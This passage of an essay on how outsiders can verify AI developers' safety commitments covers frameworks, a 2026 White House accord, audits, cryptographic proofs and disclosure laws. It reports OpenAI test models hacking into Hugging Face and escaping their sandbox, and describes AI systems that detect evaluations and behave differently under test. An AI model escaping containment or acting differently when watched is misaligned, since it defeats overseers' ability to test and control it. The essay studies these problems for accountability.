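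A harder problem with danger levels is that a precise rule is not much help if nobody can tell whether its condition has been met. Anthropic (2026) describes such a case in its announcement of version 3.0. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk of their helping someone to make a weapon is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

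A single company may also be unable to provide some of the protections. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A developer that had promised such security would have to stop work indefinitely or break its promise.

Anthropic's broadest argument is that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could be less safe. This deserves to be taken seriously, although any developer can use it to excuse almost anything. Anthropic gave up the stricter promise because it forecast this situation, which it acknowledges "has not yet arisen".

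These reasons justify changing the rules, but not letting the developer change them alone and without notice. A developer could announce each revision three months ahead, apply it only to models it has not yet begun to train, or ask an outside body to agree to it. It would keep nearly all the benefit of learning from experience, but could no longer escape a rule as soon as it became burdensome.

Outsiders can also look at whether the changes make the rules stricter or looser. A company that follows the evidence should sometimes make them stricter. Anthropic did so in March 2025, for example, when it added a danger level for models that could substantially help a moderately well-resourced state develop weapons.

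### Promises that companies kept at a cost

OpenAI seems to have given up something valuable to follow its safety framework in August 2026, which suggests that such frameworks are more than empty promises. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in its framework, for cyberattacks. It said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes as a requirement of the framework.

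Eleven days later, OpenAI confirmed a pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which states that the company "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold after the two weeks, according to a statement in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

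Fortune also reports that OpenAI had "determined" that Astra was a Critical risk, but OpenAI itself wrote only that the model "may meet" the threshold. The company deserves credit for not using this uncertainty as a reason to carry on, as a developer that wanted to avoid its commitment could have done.

Other facts make the episode less impressive. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Several experts said in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that those models appeared to have already reached the Critical level. If they were right, the pause came weeks late. OpenAI applies its own threshold, so nobody outside the company could settle the question. OpenAI was also under public pressure after the hack, so even a careless developer would have had a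 motive to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted this. Such a delay is a real sacrifice in a competitive market. But it is better evidence about Anthropic's current leaders than about its policy, because they chose to wait when no incident forced them to, and their successors could choose differently.

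Both episodes are much better evidence of care than a published pledge. The August pause also shows that a written threshold can have an effect even without a penalty. Once OpenAI had publicly named a level at which it would stop, its staff and journalists could ask whether it had reached that level, and the company had to answer.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies signed a new set of commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. All except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. In the new accord, each company agreed to four layers of control.

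1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

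Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcing it, and quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wants legal liability and regulation instead. The companies left room for that in the accord, which states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

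The accord had no dates at first. In early December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. (The December list has SpaceX in place of xAI.)

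The table rates the accord and the earlier commitments on three of the four properties. They hardly differ on the fourth, the consequences of a breach, because none of them carries its own penalty and a company that breaks one mainly risks its reputation.

| Commitment | Precision | What outsiders can observe | Who can revise it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Low | Whatever each company chooses to publish | No fixed procedure; the White House changed which models they covered after two months |
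| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | High for procedures, lower for danger levels | Regular risk reports and some outside reviews | Anthropic's board |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 version | Named danger levels, which OpenAI applies itself | Mostly what OpenAI announces | OpenAI |
| White House accord, 2026 | High for dates, low for the controls themselves | Whether a company has hired an auditor | No fixed procedure; the companies will meet to update standards |

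The dates are an improvement because they let anyone ask the six companies on 1 January 2027 who their auditors are. A company that has hired an auditor can easily prove it and has no security reason to keep the name secret. Under Grossman and Milgrom's argument, refusing to answer would therefore be a much worse sign than silence about how a company protects its model weights.

A satisfactory answer would show much less, because a careless company can hire an auditor by the deadline about as cheaply as a careful one, especially if it may decide for itself who counts as independent. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, which go to a committee of its own board. The auditor's work also depends on standards that the company writes for itself, which are not due until a month after the deadline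 for hiring the auditor.

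## Why stated practices are hard to check

Finding out whether a company routinely does what it claims is much harder than finding out who its auditor is. A developer might state, for example, "we test every model for dangerous capabilities before deployment", where a dangerous capability is something like the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. The claim sounds precise, but an outsider who tries to check it can fail at several points, and at most of them a careful developer looks the same as a careless one.

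### What the words allow

The statement can be true in a much narrower sense than a reader would expect.

| Words | What a reader may assume | What would be enough to make it true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "every model" | Every version that anyone uses | Each new flagship model, but not later updates |
| "test" | A serious attempt to bring out the capability | A short multiple-choice quiz |
| "dangerous capabilities" | Anything that could seriously harm people | Two or three capabilities from the developer's own list |
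| "before deployment" | Before anyone uses the model | Before the public can use it |

Suppose a developer trains 3 new models in one year, releases 12 updates to them and keeps 5 more versions for its own staff. A reader may think the developer has promised to test all 20 versions, while the developer may think its promise covers only the 3 new models. The researchers who scored the 2023 White House commitments had similar trouble with the word "generally".

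The meaning of "deployment" matters because a model can do harm before any customer uses it, as OpenAI's models did when they hacked into Hugging Face during a test. A promise about what happens before public release does not cover internal use by staff or a test that goes wrong.

### What researchers find when they can check

Even if a developer defines its terms, the test records stay on its own computers, so outsiders cannot tell how often its statements about testing are false. App privacy policies are roughly comparable, but researchers can check them. A policy states what data the app collects and who receives it. Researchers can install the app on a device they control, intercept the data it sends, and compare that data with the policy.

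In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Andow, Mahmud and colleagues (2020) compared the privacy policies of 13,796 Android apps with the sensitive data each app sent during tests. For up to 42.4 percent of the apps, the policy omitted or misstated at least some of the data sent. For 5.2 percent, the policy denied collecting or sharing a type of data that the researchers saw the app send. For example, the policy for Furby BOOM!, a game with over 10 million downloads, stated that the game sent no device ID to anyone, but it sent the phone's identification number to Unity, the company behind its game engine. For 40.4 percent of the data flows to outside companies, the policy mentioned only "third parties", which was too vague to be false and left users to guess which companies received the data.

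Newer studies also find many mismatches. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested apps from the Spanish Google Play store, including many from public bodies. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) examined apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. *SoK* (2026), a review of this research, describes an earlier study of apps for Oculus virtual-reality headsets.

| Source | What the researchers checked | How much did not match |
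| --- | --- | --- |
| Andow and colleagues | 13,796 Android apps that sent sensitive data | Up to 42.4% of apps |
| Moran and colleagues | 2,187 Android apps with a valid policy | 22.5% of apps |
| *AVP-Inspect* | 247 Vision Pro apps that sent any network traffic | 76% of apps |
| *SoK* | Data flows from Oculus apps | About 70% of data flows |

These rates are not directly comparable. Moran and colleagues included apps that sent no personal data. Without those, their rate would be 491 of 1,248 apps, or 39 percent, close to the 2020 figure. The Vision Pro rate is higher partly because the researchers checked three kinds of disclosure for each app and counted a mismatch with any one of them.

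Many of the mismatches were minor. In the Spanish study, 18.9 percent of policies failed to mention details such as the phone's model, but only 0.5 percent failed to mention location data. Most mismatches seem to come from ignorance rather than deceit. Developers build apps partly from other companies' ready-made code, such as advertising and analytics tools, and may not know what data that code sends. Only 9.1 percent of the omissions from Vision Pro privacy policies involved data that the developer itself collected. Public bodies have little to gain from hiding a phone's model, yet their policies left something out for 49.5 percent of apps, compared with 15.1 percent for popular commercial apps.

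These rates shouldn't be applied to AI developers, which are few and mostly large. But the studies show that an organisation can sincerely misdescribe its own practices, so evidence that a developer is honest doesn't establish that it tests every model. The studies also depended on data that researchers could intercept, and a company's internal safety tests produce nothing similar for outsiders to observe.

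### Whether people use the model that was tested

Businesses usually reach an AI model through an API, a service that receives text from their software and returns the model's answer. They cannot see which model produced it. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta released, and found that 11 gave a different pattern of answers. The difference need not be fraud, since a provider may compress a model to save money or adjust it to add a feature. But the results of a safety test on Meta's original may not apply to the altered version.

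Unofficial resellers can be much worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 models from three of these resellers with a fingerprinting method, which identifies a model by its answers to carefully chosen questions, and 11 failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's official service for Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82 percent right, while the resellers' supposed versions got about 37 percent. Fingerprints are only probabilistic evidence, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a reseller that passes once may change models later.

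A provider could also save money by using a cheaper model for only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a way to detect this even though honest providers also change settings without saying so. The auditor runs the advertised model on its own computer and calculates how likely that model would be to write each of the provider's answers. A change of settings tends to make all the answers somewhat more or less likely, so the method corrects for any overall shift and then counts the answers that are still very unlikely.

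When a provider replaced 10 percent of its answers, the method detected this with 200 requests at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9 percent of the time. But it detected nothing, even with 400 requests, in one set-up where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform.

Compression can be even harder to detect from text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained programs to distinguish compressed models from the originals by their text, but the programs did no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much, because its answers often identify its family but not its size or whether it has been compressed, and a provider can instruct it to give a false name.

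All of these methods need something to compare a model's answers with, such as Meta's published weights or Google's official service. When a developer keeps its weights secret and runs the official service itself, outsiders have no independent copy of the version it tested. They could notice a change by comparing this month's answers with last month's, but they would not know which version the developer had tested.

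### When a system behaves differently under test

In the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, software in cars detected official tests and behaved differently during them. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues point out in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) that someone could program an AI system to do the same. Cai and colleagues describe a simple version, in which a provider recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the advertised model.

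A model may also adapt without anyone intending it to. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported in *User awareness in frontier models* that models change their behaviour depending on who they think is asking. They gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, some of them well-known people in AI and others ordinary members of the public. With the well-known people, the models reasoned more often and were 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had just said they would. The models refused borderline requests about as often for both groups. A smaller comparison of 24 models from six families found similar shifts in most of them.

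These effects are small, and the researchers found nothing obviously harmful in them. But they suggest that models may behave slightly differently for a famous evaluator than for an ordinary customer. A test that uses invented people may miss behaviour that appears only with real names. Reading the models' reasoning would seldom have revealed the cause, because it contained a mention of recognising the user in less than 1 percent of the main trials.

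Auditors disagree about how to test models. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants to sample models' behavior when they don't detect that they are being observed, Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right. Ordinary conversations are the best evidence of how a model treats ordinary users, but auditors should test whether a model can help make a weapon before it does so in one of those conversations.

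### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. Publishing test questions about biological weapons with a model's correct answers might help someone build such a weapon. Records of how people use a model can include private conversations, and competitors would like to have the model's weights. Secrecy can also make a test better. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, want to hide an auditor's questions from the developer so that it cannot cheat. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers a public agency that uses AI to help score grant applications. If applicants knew exactly how the model scored applications, they could write for the model instead of proposing better science.

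A company with something to hide can give the same reasons for not disclosing its practices as an honest company. Dun & Bradstreet, for instance, claimed trade secrecy for a credit assessment after giving the customer information that a court thought was false.

A reason for secrecy may cover only some of the facts a developer withholds. Security may justify hiding a test's questions about weapons, but it hardly justifies hiding the date of the test, or how many tests the developer planned and how many it finished. If every developer hides its questions, readers can't infer anything about a particular developer from that. Hiding the date or refusing to name an auditor is a worse sign.

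### Whistleblowers and logs

Employees can reveal things that no outside test would find, such as a skipped test or an unusually narrow definition of "model". Whether anyone speaks up depends on how many people know and how safe they feel. Suppose each person who knows about a skipped test has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, and each decides independently. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 64 percent, but if only 5 know, it is 10 percent. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 5 percent, these figures would rise to 92 and 23 percent. Silence from a small team is therefore weak evidence that no test was skipped.

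Legal protection for employees who report problems also tends to be limited. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, protects employees who report serious dangers or breaches of the Act to the authorities, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who reports the same problem does not get that protection. An employee may also be mistaken or hold a grudge, so someone still has to examine the evidence.

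Tamper-evident logs make it harder for a company to change its records unnoticed. Each log entry includes a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a completely different code, so altering an old entry would break the chain from that point on. If the company regularly sends the latest hash to a regulator, it cannot secretly rebuild the whole chain. In Bicakci's design, each grant application gets a signed and dated record that links the original document, the text the model read, the scoring rules, and the result.

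A log can still be false from the start, or incomplete. If a model has a 50 percent chance of passing a test on each run, a developer that runs the test five times has a 97 percent chance of at least one pass, and it could log only a passing run. To prevent this, the developer could record its test plan before the first run, so that any missing results would be obvious.

### Hardware that can show which program ran

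Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. When a program starts there, the chip calculates a hash of it and signs the hash with a secret key that nobody can extract. This process, called remote attestation, lets an outsider check the signature with the manufacturer and compare the hash with that of the program they expected.

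Schnabl and colleagues use it to test a model without requiring the developer and the auditor to trust each other. The developer uploads its encrypted model and the auditor uploads the test. The program runs the test inside the protected area and publishes a signed record that links the model's hash, the test's hash and the score. Later, another protected program can answer customers' questions, but only after checking that its model has the same hash. Each answer comes with a signed record, so a customer can confirm that the answer came from the tested model.

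The prototype was slow and expensive. Running a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, it produced 1.84 tokens, or pieces of words, per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary set-up with a graphics chip. It cost 5.80 dollars per 100,000 tokens instead of 0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in protection could reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal cost. Everyone would still have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack this kind of hardware. Bicakci adds that attestation can show that the right model processed the right document under the right rules, but not that it made a good decision.

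### A zero-knowledge proof, step by step

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) use such proofs in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* to show how a secret model scored on a public test. The proofs rely on mathematics, so the person checking the score does not have to trust a chip manufacturer.

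In a simplified example of the method, a tiny model has two secret weights, 3 and 2, and two numbers describe each request. The model multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 2, adds the results, and refuses any request that scores 10 or more. A test request for help with a weapon has the numbers 1 and 4, so it scores 3 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 11 and the model refuses it.

1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, which commits it to this model.
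2. It breaks the calculation into small steps. Here they are a = first weight × 1, b = second weight × 4, and score = a + b.
3. It runs the model and commits to the values of a and b without revealing them.
4. Each step now has an error, which is the difference between its two sides. If the developer calculated honestly, all three errors are zero.
5. The checker picks a random number r and asks for proof that (first error) + r × (second error) + r² × (third error) = 0. The cryptography lets the checker confirm this without seeing the weights, a or b.

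Now suppose the developer's real weights are 1 and 2. The true score is 9, so the model would help with the weapon, but the developer wants to prove the score is 11. The developer has to enter at least one false value, and the table shows one attempt.

| | Honest developer, weights 3 and 2 | Cheating developer, weights 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value entered for a | 3 | 7 (should be 1) |
| Value entered for b | 8 | 3 (should be 8) |
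| Claimed score | 11 | 11 (but 7 + 3 = 10) |
| Three errors | 0, 0, 0 | −6, 5, −1 |
| Sum to check | 0 for every r | −6 + 5r − r² |

The cheating developer's sum is zero only if r is 2 or 3. Any other false values would also pass for at most two choices of r, because an equation of this kind has at most two solutions. Real systems choose r from more than 10^76 possibilities after the developer has committed to its values, so cheating has practically no chance of success. Large models need far more steps, but the same principle applies. A computer can derive r from the commitments, so anyone can check the finished proof without contacting the developer.

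The developer repeats this for every question in the test. It may not want to publish all the scores, since anyone could work out both weights in this example from two of them. With a real model, a competitor might use the answers to train a copy. The developer can use a further proof to reveal only the total, such as "refused 98 of 100 requests".

Customers can later use the same method to challenge an answer they doubt, and the developer then has to prove that the answer came from weights with the published hash. If a developer secretly used another model for 10 percent of its answers, it would have a 99 percent chance of failing at least one of 44 challenges to randomly chosen answers. Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that without such challenges, a developer could prove things about one model while running another.

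The main practical obstacle is the computing time that proofs take. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one run of a language model with only 250,000 parameters. Newer methods are much faster. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system called zkLLM took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, one machine would need four and a half days to prove a test of 1,000 questions, with one run each. The paper's method creates proofs in milliseconds by revealing values along a path through the network instead of proving every step. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to training and reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models with between 0.125 and 13 billion parameters, not counting the initial commitment to the weights.

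Even a free and instant proof would show only that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. South and colleagues write that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The 100 requests in the example might all be in English, while the model complies with the same requests in another language. The developer might have trained the model on those exact requests, or the model might detect that they are a test.

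Tests for dangerous capabilities have a further problem, because the developer wants the model to fail at the task. If its staff ask for help with a weapon once, clumsily, and the model gives a useless answer, the developer can prove that result as rigorously as any other. A more determined user might still get the help by asking again more skillfully.

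## What disclosure can and cannot do for accountability

Most people who depend on a developer's safety tests have only what the developer publishes, and few will check a cryptographic proof of the results. Suppose a developer reports on its website that its model refused 98 of 100 requests for help with a weapon. Five things have to happen before that report helps anyone hold the developer to account.

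1. The developer publishes the result.
2. The result is true.
3. It reaches someone who can understand it.
4. That person judges it against a standard, such as a rule that models must refuse at least 99 of the 100 requests.
5. The judgement leads to a consequence, such as a fine or a lost contract.

If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time when the previous steps have succeeded, the whole chain succeeds 33 percent of the time. Making publication certain would raise this to 41 percent. If nobody ever imposes a consequence, publishing more does not increase accountability in Bovens's sense.

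### How each step can fail

Companies sometimes go to court to avoid disclosure. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) describes xAI's lawsuit against a California law that requires generative AI developers to reveal what is in their training data. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

A company can also publish something false without knowing it. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its models' attack on Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. If OpenAI had published a report in the meantime on how well it contained its models, it could have believed the report and still been wrong.

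Even a true report may not mean much to its readers. Anthropic's 2025 report on its Claude 4 models runs to more than 100 pages, and few customers could tell a good test from a bad one. Experts also have trouble judging the tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely reveals a test's exact conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

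Someone who understands what 98 refusals out of 100 means still has to know whether that is good enough. California's law on frontier AI does not settle this. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that it set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer that reported 60 refusals out of 100 could also comply.

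The last step fails when nobody with power over the publisher acts on what they read. For example, no one made Amsterdam correct the outdated claims in its register entry.

### O'Neill, and Ananny and Crawford

O'Neill criticised transparency more broadly in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. She argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that transparency removes secrecy without necessarily reducing deception. It may even increase deception, because people tend to write evasively when they know that everything they write will become public. For example, an employer who expects a former employee to read a reference may write a bland one from which the next employer learns nothing. In later work she added that disclosure isn't the same as communication, since an organisation can publish a document that nobody reads or understands.

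A developer's safety report has a similar problem. Its readers include journalists, competitors and lawyers, so the safest report for the developer contains few statements that anyone could prove false. But O'Neill's argument applies more to prose than to facts that others can check. The makers of Furby BOOM! published an inaccurate privacy policy, and researchers could show this only because they had a policy to compare with the game's behaviour.

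Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford applied similar doubts to algorithms in *Seeing without Knowing* (2016), which lists ten limits of transparency. For example, information has little effect on organisations powerful enough to ignore it, and an organisation can hide an important fact by publishing it among thousands of trivial ones. They also warn that people can see inside a system without understanding it, and that the system may have changed by the time anyone looks. They recommend examining how a system's code, data, staff and institutions work together, because looking inside one component can miss the problem.

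Disclosure can fail in these ways, but neither O'Neill nor Ananny and Crawford measured how often it does. Some disclosure schemes have changed what organisations do.

### Schemes that worked

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades. Inspectors score each restaurant out of 100, and a card near the entrance shows an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89, or a C for 70 to 79. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hygiene scores rose and that customers responded to the grades. Restaurants with an A earned 5.7 percent more than before, while those with a C earned 1 percent less. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent.

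The last result has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found in 2019 that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history struck the south of the state before grading began and faded at about the time grading started. Illness fell in the same way in other southern counties that had not changed how they graded restaurants. The grades seem to have changed where people ate and how restaurants scored, but there is no good evidence that they prevented illness. Some of the rise in scores may have come from inspectors rounding up, since scores bunched at 90.

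Reports on drinking water have better evidence behind them. In the late 1990s, US water suppliers had to start telling their customers each year about any violations of drinking-water standards, and larger suppliers had to mail the report to every household. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead estimated in 2008 that this reduced violations by larger suppliers in Massachusetts by 30 to 44 percent. Households can rarely change their water supplier, so the pressure probably came from complaints and embarrassment. (Suppliers also submit their own test results, so a little of the improvement could be less honest reporting.)

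Here is how the two schemes compare with a typical safety report from an AI developer.

| | Restaurant grade | Water report | AI safety report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who establishes the facts | A county inspector | The supplier, using certified laboratories | Mostly the developer |
| Standard | Fixed cut-offs for A, B and C | Legal limits for each contaminant | Danger levels that the developer chose |
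| How people receive it | On a card at the restaurant | By mail | On a website, if they look for it |
| What they can do | Eat elsewhere | Complain to officials | Change provider, if they are customers |

In both the restaurant and water schemes, someone other than the discloser set the standard, and the information went directly to the people it concerned. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that information has to become part of people's ordinary decisions, and the disclosing organisation has to notice those decisions and respond to them. A diner can quickly use a grade to choose where to eat, but a welfare claimant can't use a safety report this way because she has no other welfare office to go to.

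A simple published number can also make things worse. In 2003, David Dranove and colleagues found that when New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, hospitals responded partly by choosing healthier patients, and sicker patients did worse. The rates were adjusted for how ill patients were, but surgeons knew more about their patients than the adjustment captured. An AI developer whose sales depended on a refusal rate would have a similar reason to prefer a test with easy requests.

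### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much developers disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models used to build other products. A team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched it in 2023. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, it has 100 indicators, each worth one point, covering how a company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it.

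The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, covers 13 companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven of them, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their main models. The index team compiled the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes as a significant drop. The average had been 37 in 2023. IBM scored highest, at 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The same source notes that those two shared nothing about their training data or their models' risks.

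The team changed many of the indicators in 2025 and scored several companies for the first time, so the fall in the average score from 58 to 40 does not show that every company became more secretive. Without xAI and Midjourney, the average would have been about 45. Harder questions may explain part of the remaining drop from 58.

The scores suggest that companies disclose what their customers ask for. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses got about five times as many points as the other nine on "upstream" matters, such as data and computing power. Business customers often employ people to read such documents. The five companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, scored in the middle. The Index team suspects that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but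 gain little from a high one.

A high score shows that a company discloses a lot, not that its model is safe. Suppose one developer publishes that its model complied with 40 of 100 dangerous requests, and another publishes nothing about a model that refused all 100. The first developer earns the point for disclosing risk, although its model is less safe. The Index can't correct for this, because it doesn't test the models. The scores also go out of date quickly. The 2025 edition assessed OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

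Still, the Index may encourage disclosure. Stanford CRFM reported in 2024 that all eight companies in both of the first two editions had improved their scores, by 19 points on average. The later fall in scores suggests that a published ranking alone doesn't keep companies transparent.

### Laws that make disclosure a duty

California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to disclose some things by law.

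| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Published | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where needed to address risks |
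| Sent only to officials | Risks from internal use; serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Full safety framework and model reports; serious incidents |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |

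Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A developer is large if it had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the Assembly committee described as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that the summary must disclose the results and whether outside evaluators took part.

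A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain why and keep the full text for at least five years (Glassman, *California's SB 53*). An investigator could therefore check later whether the stated reason was genuine.

The law therefore turns a voluntary safety framework into a legal duty, but the developer still writes the framework. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, it also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer that honestly misunderstood its own practices, as many of the app makers did, would probably fall under this exception.

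The penalty clause in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum of $1 million per violation and allows only the Attorney General to sue. It mentions only large developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller ones.

A fine of this size is a weak deterrent on its own. The developer in the earlier example would lose $50 million by delaying a release until its safeguards were ready. If it released on time and falsely claimed that they were ready, a single $1 million fine would still leave it $49 million better off than waiting, even if the state was certain to catch it. For a developer with worldwide sales of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would be $600 million. Even a 10 percent chance of that fine means an expected loss of $60 million, which is more than the developer would lose by waiting.

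New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to the Californian law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment reduced the act's fines from $10 million and $30 million to the amounts in the table. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write detailed rules. It takes effect in January 2027 and cannot be enforced before then.

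The reports New York requires from every frontier developer, large or small, are also rather thin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists their contents as the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A developer could provide all of this without revealing whether the model is dangerous.

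The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a convenient way to show compliance with the AI Act, whose duties apply whether or not they sign. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Much of the information companies disclose under the code goes to the Commission's AI Office rather than the public, and the office has the expertise and power to act on it. The Commission can fine a company that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request.

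In December 2026 the Commission's power to fine these developers was only four months old, and such cases are slow. The Commission opened an investigation of the social network X in December 2023 under a different EU law that also imposes transparency duties, and fined the company 120 million euros two years later.

### California's law and the Hugging Face attack

In an early test of SB 53, the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Even if the attack had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not the public. The EU's code covers reporting more broadly, because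 signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models.

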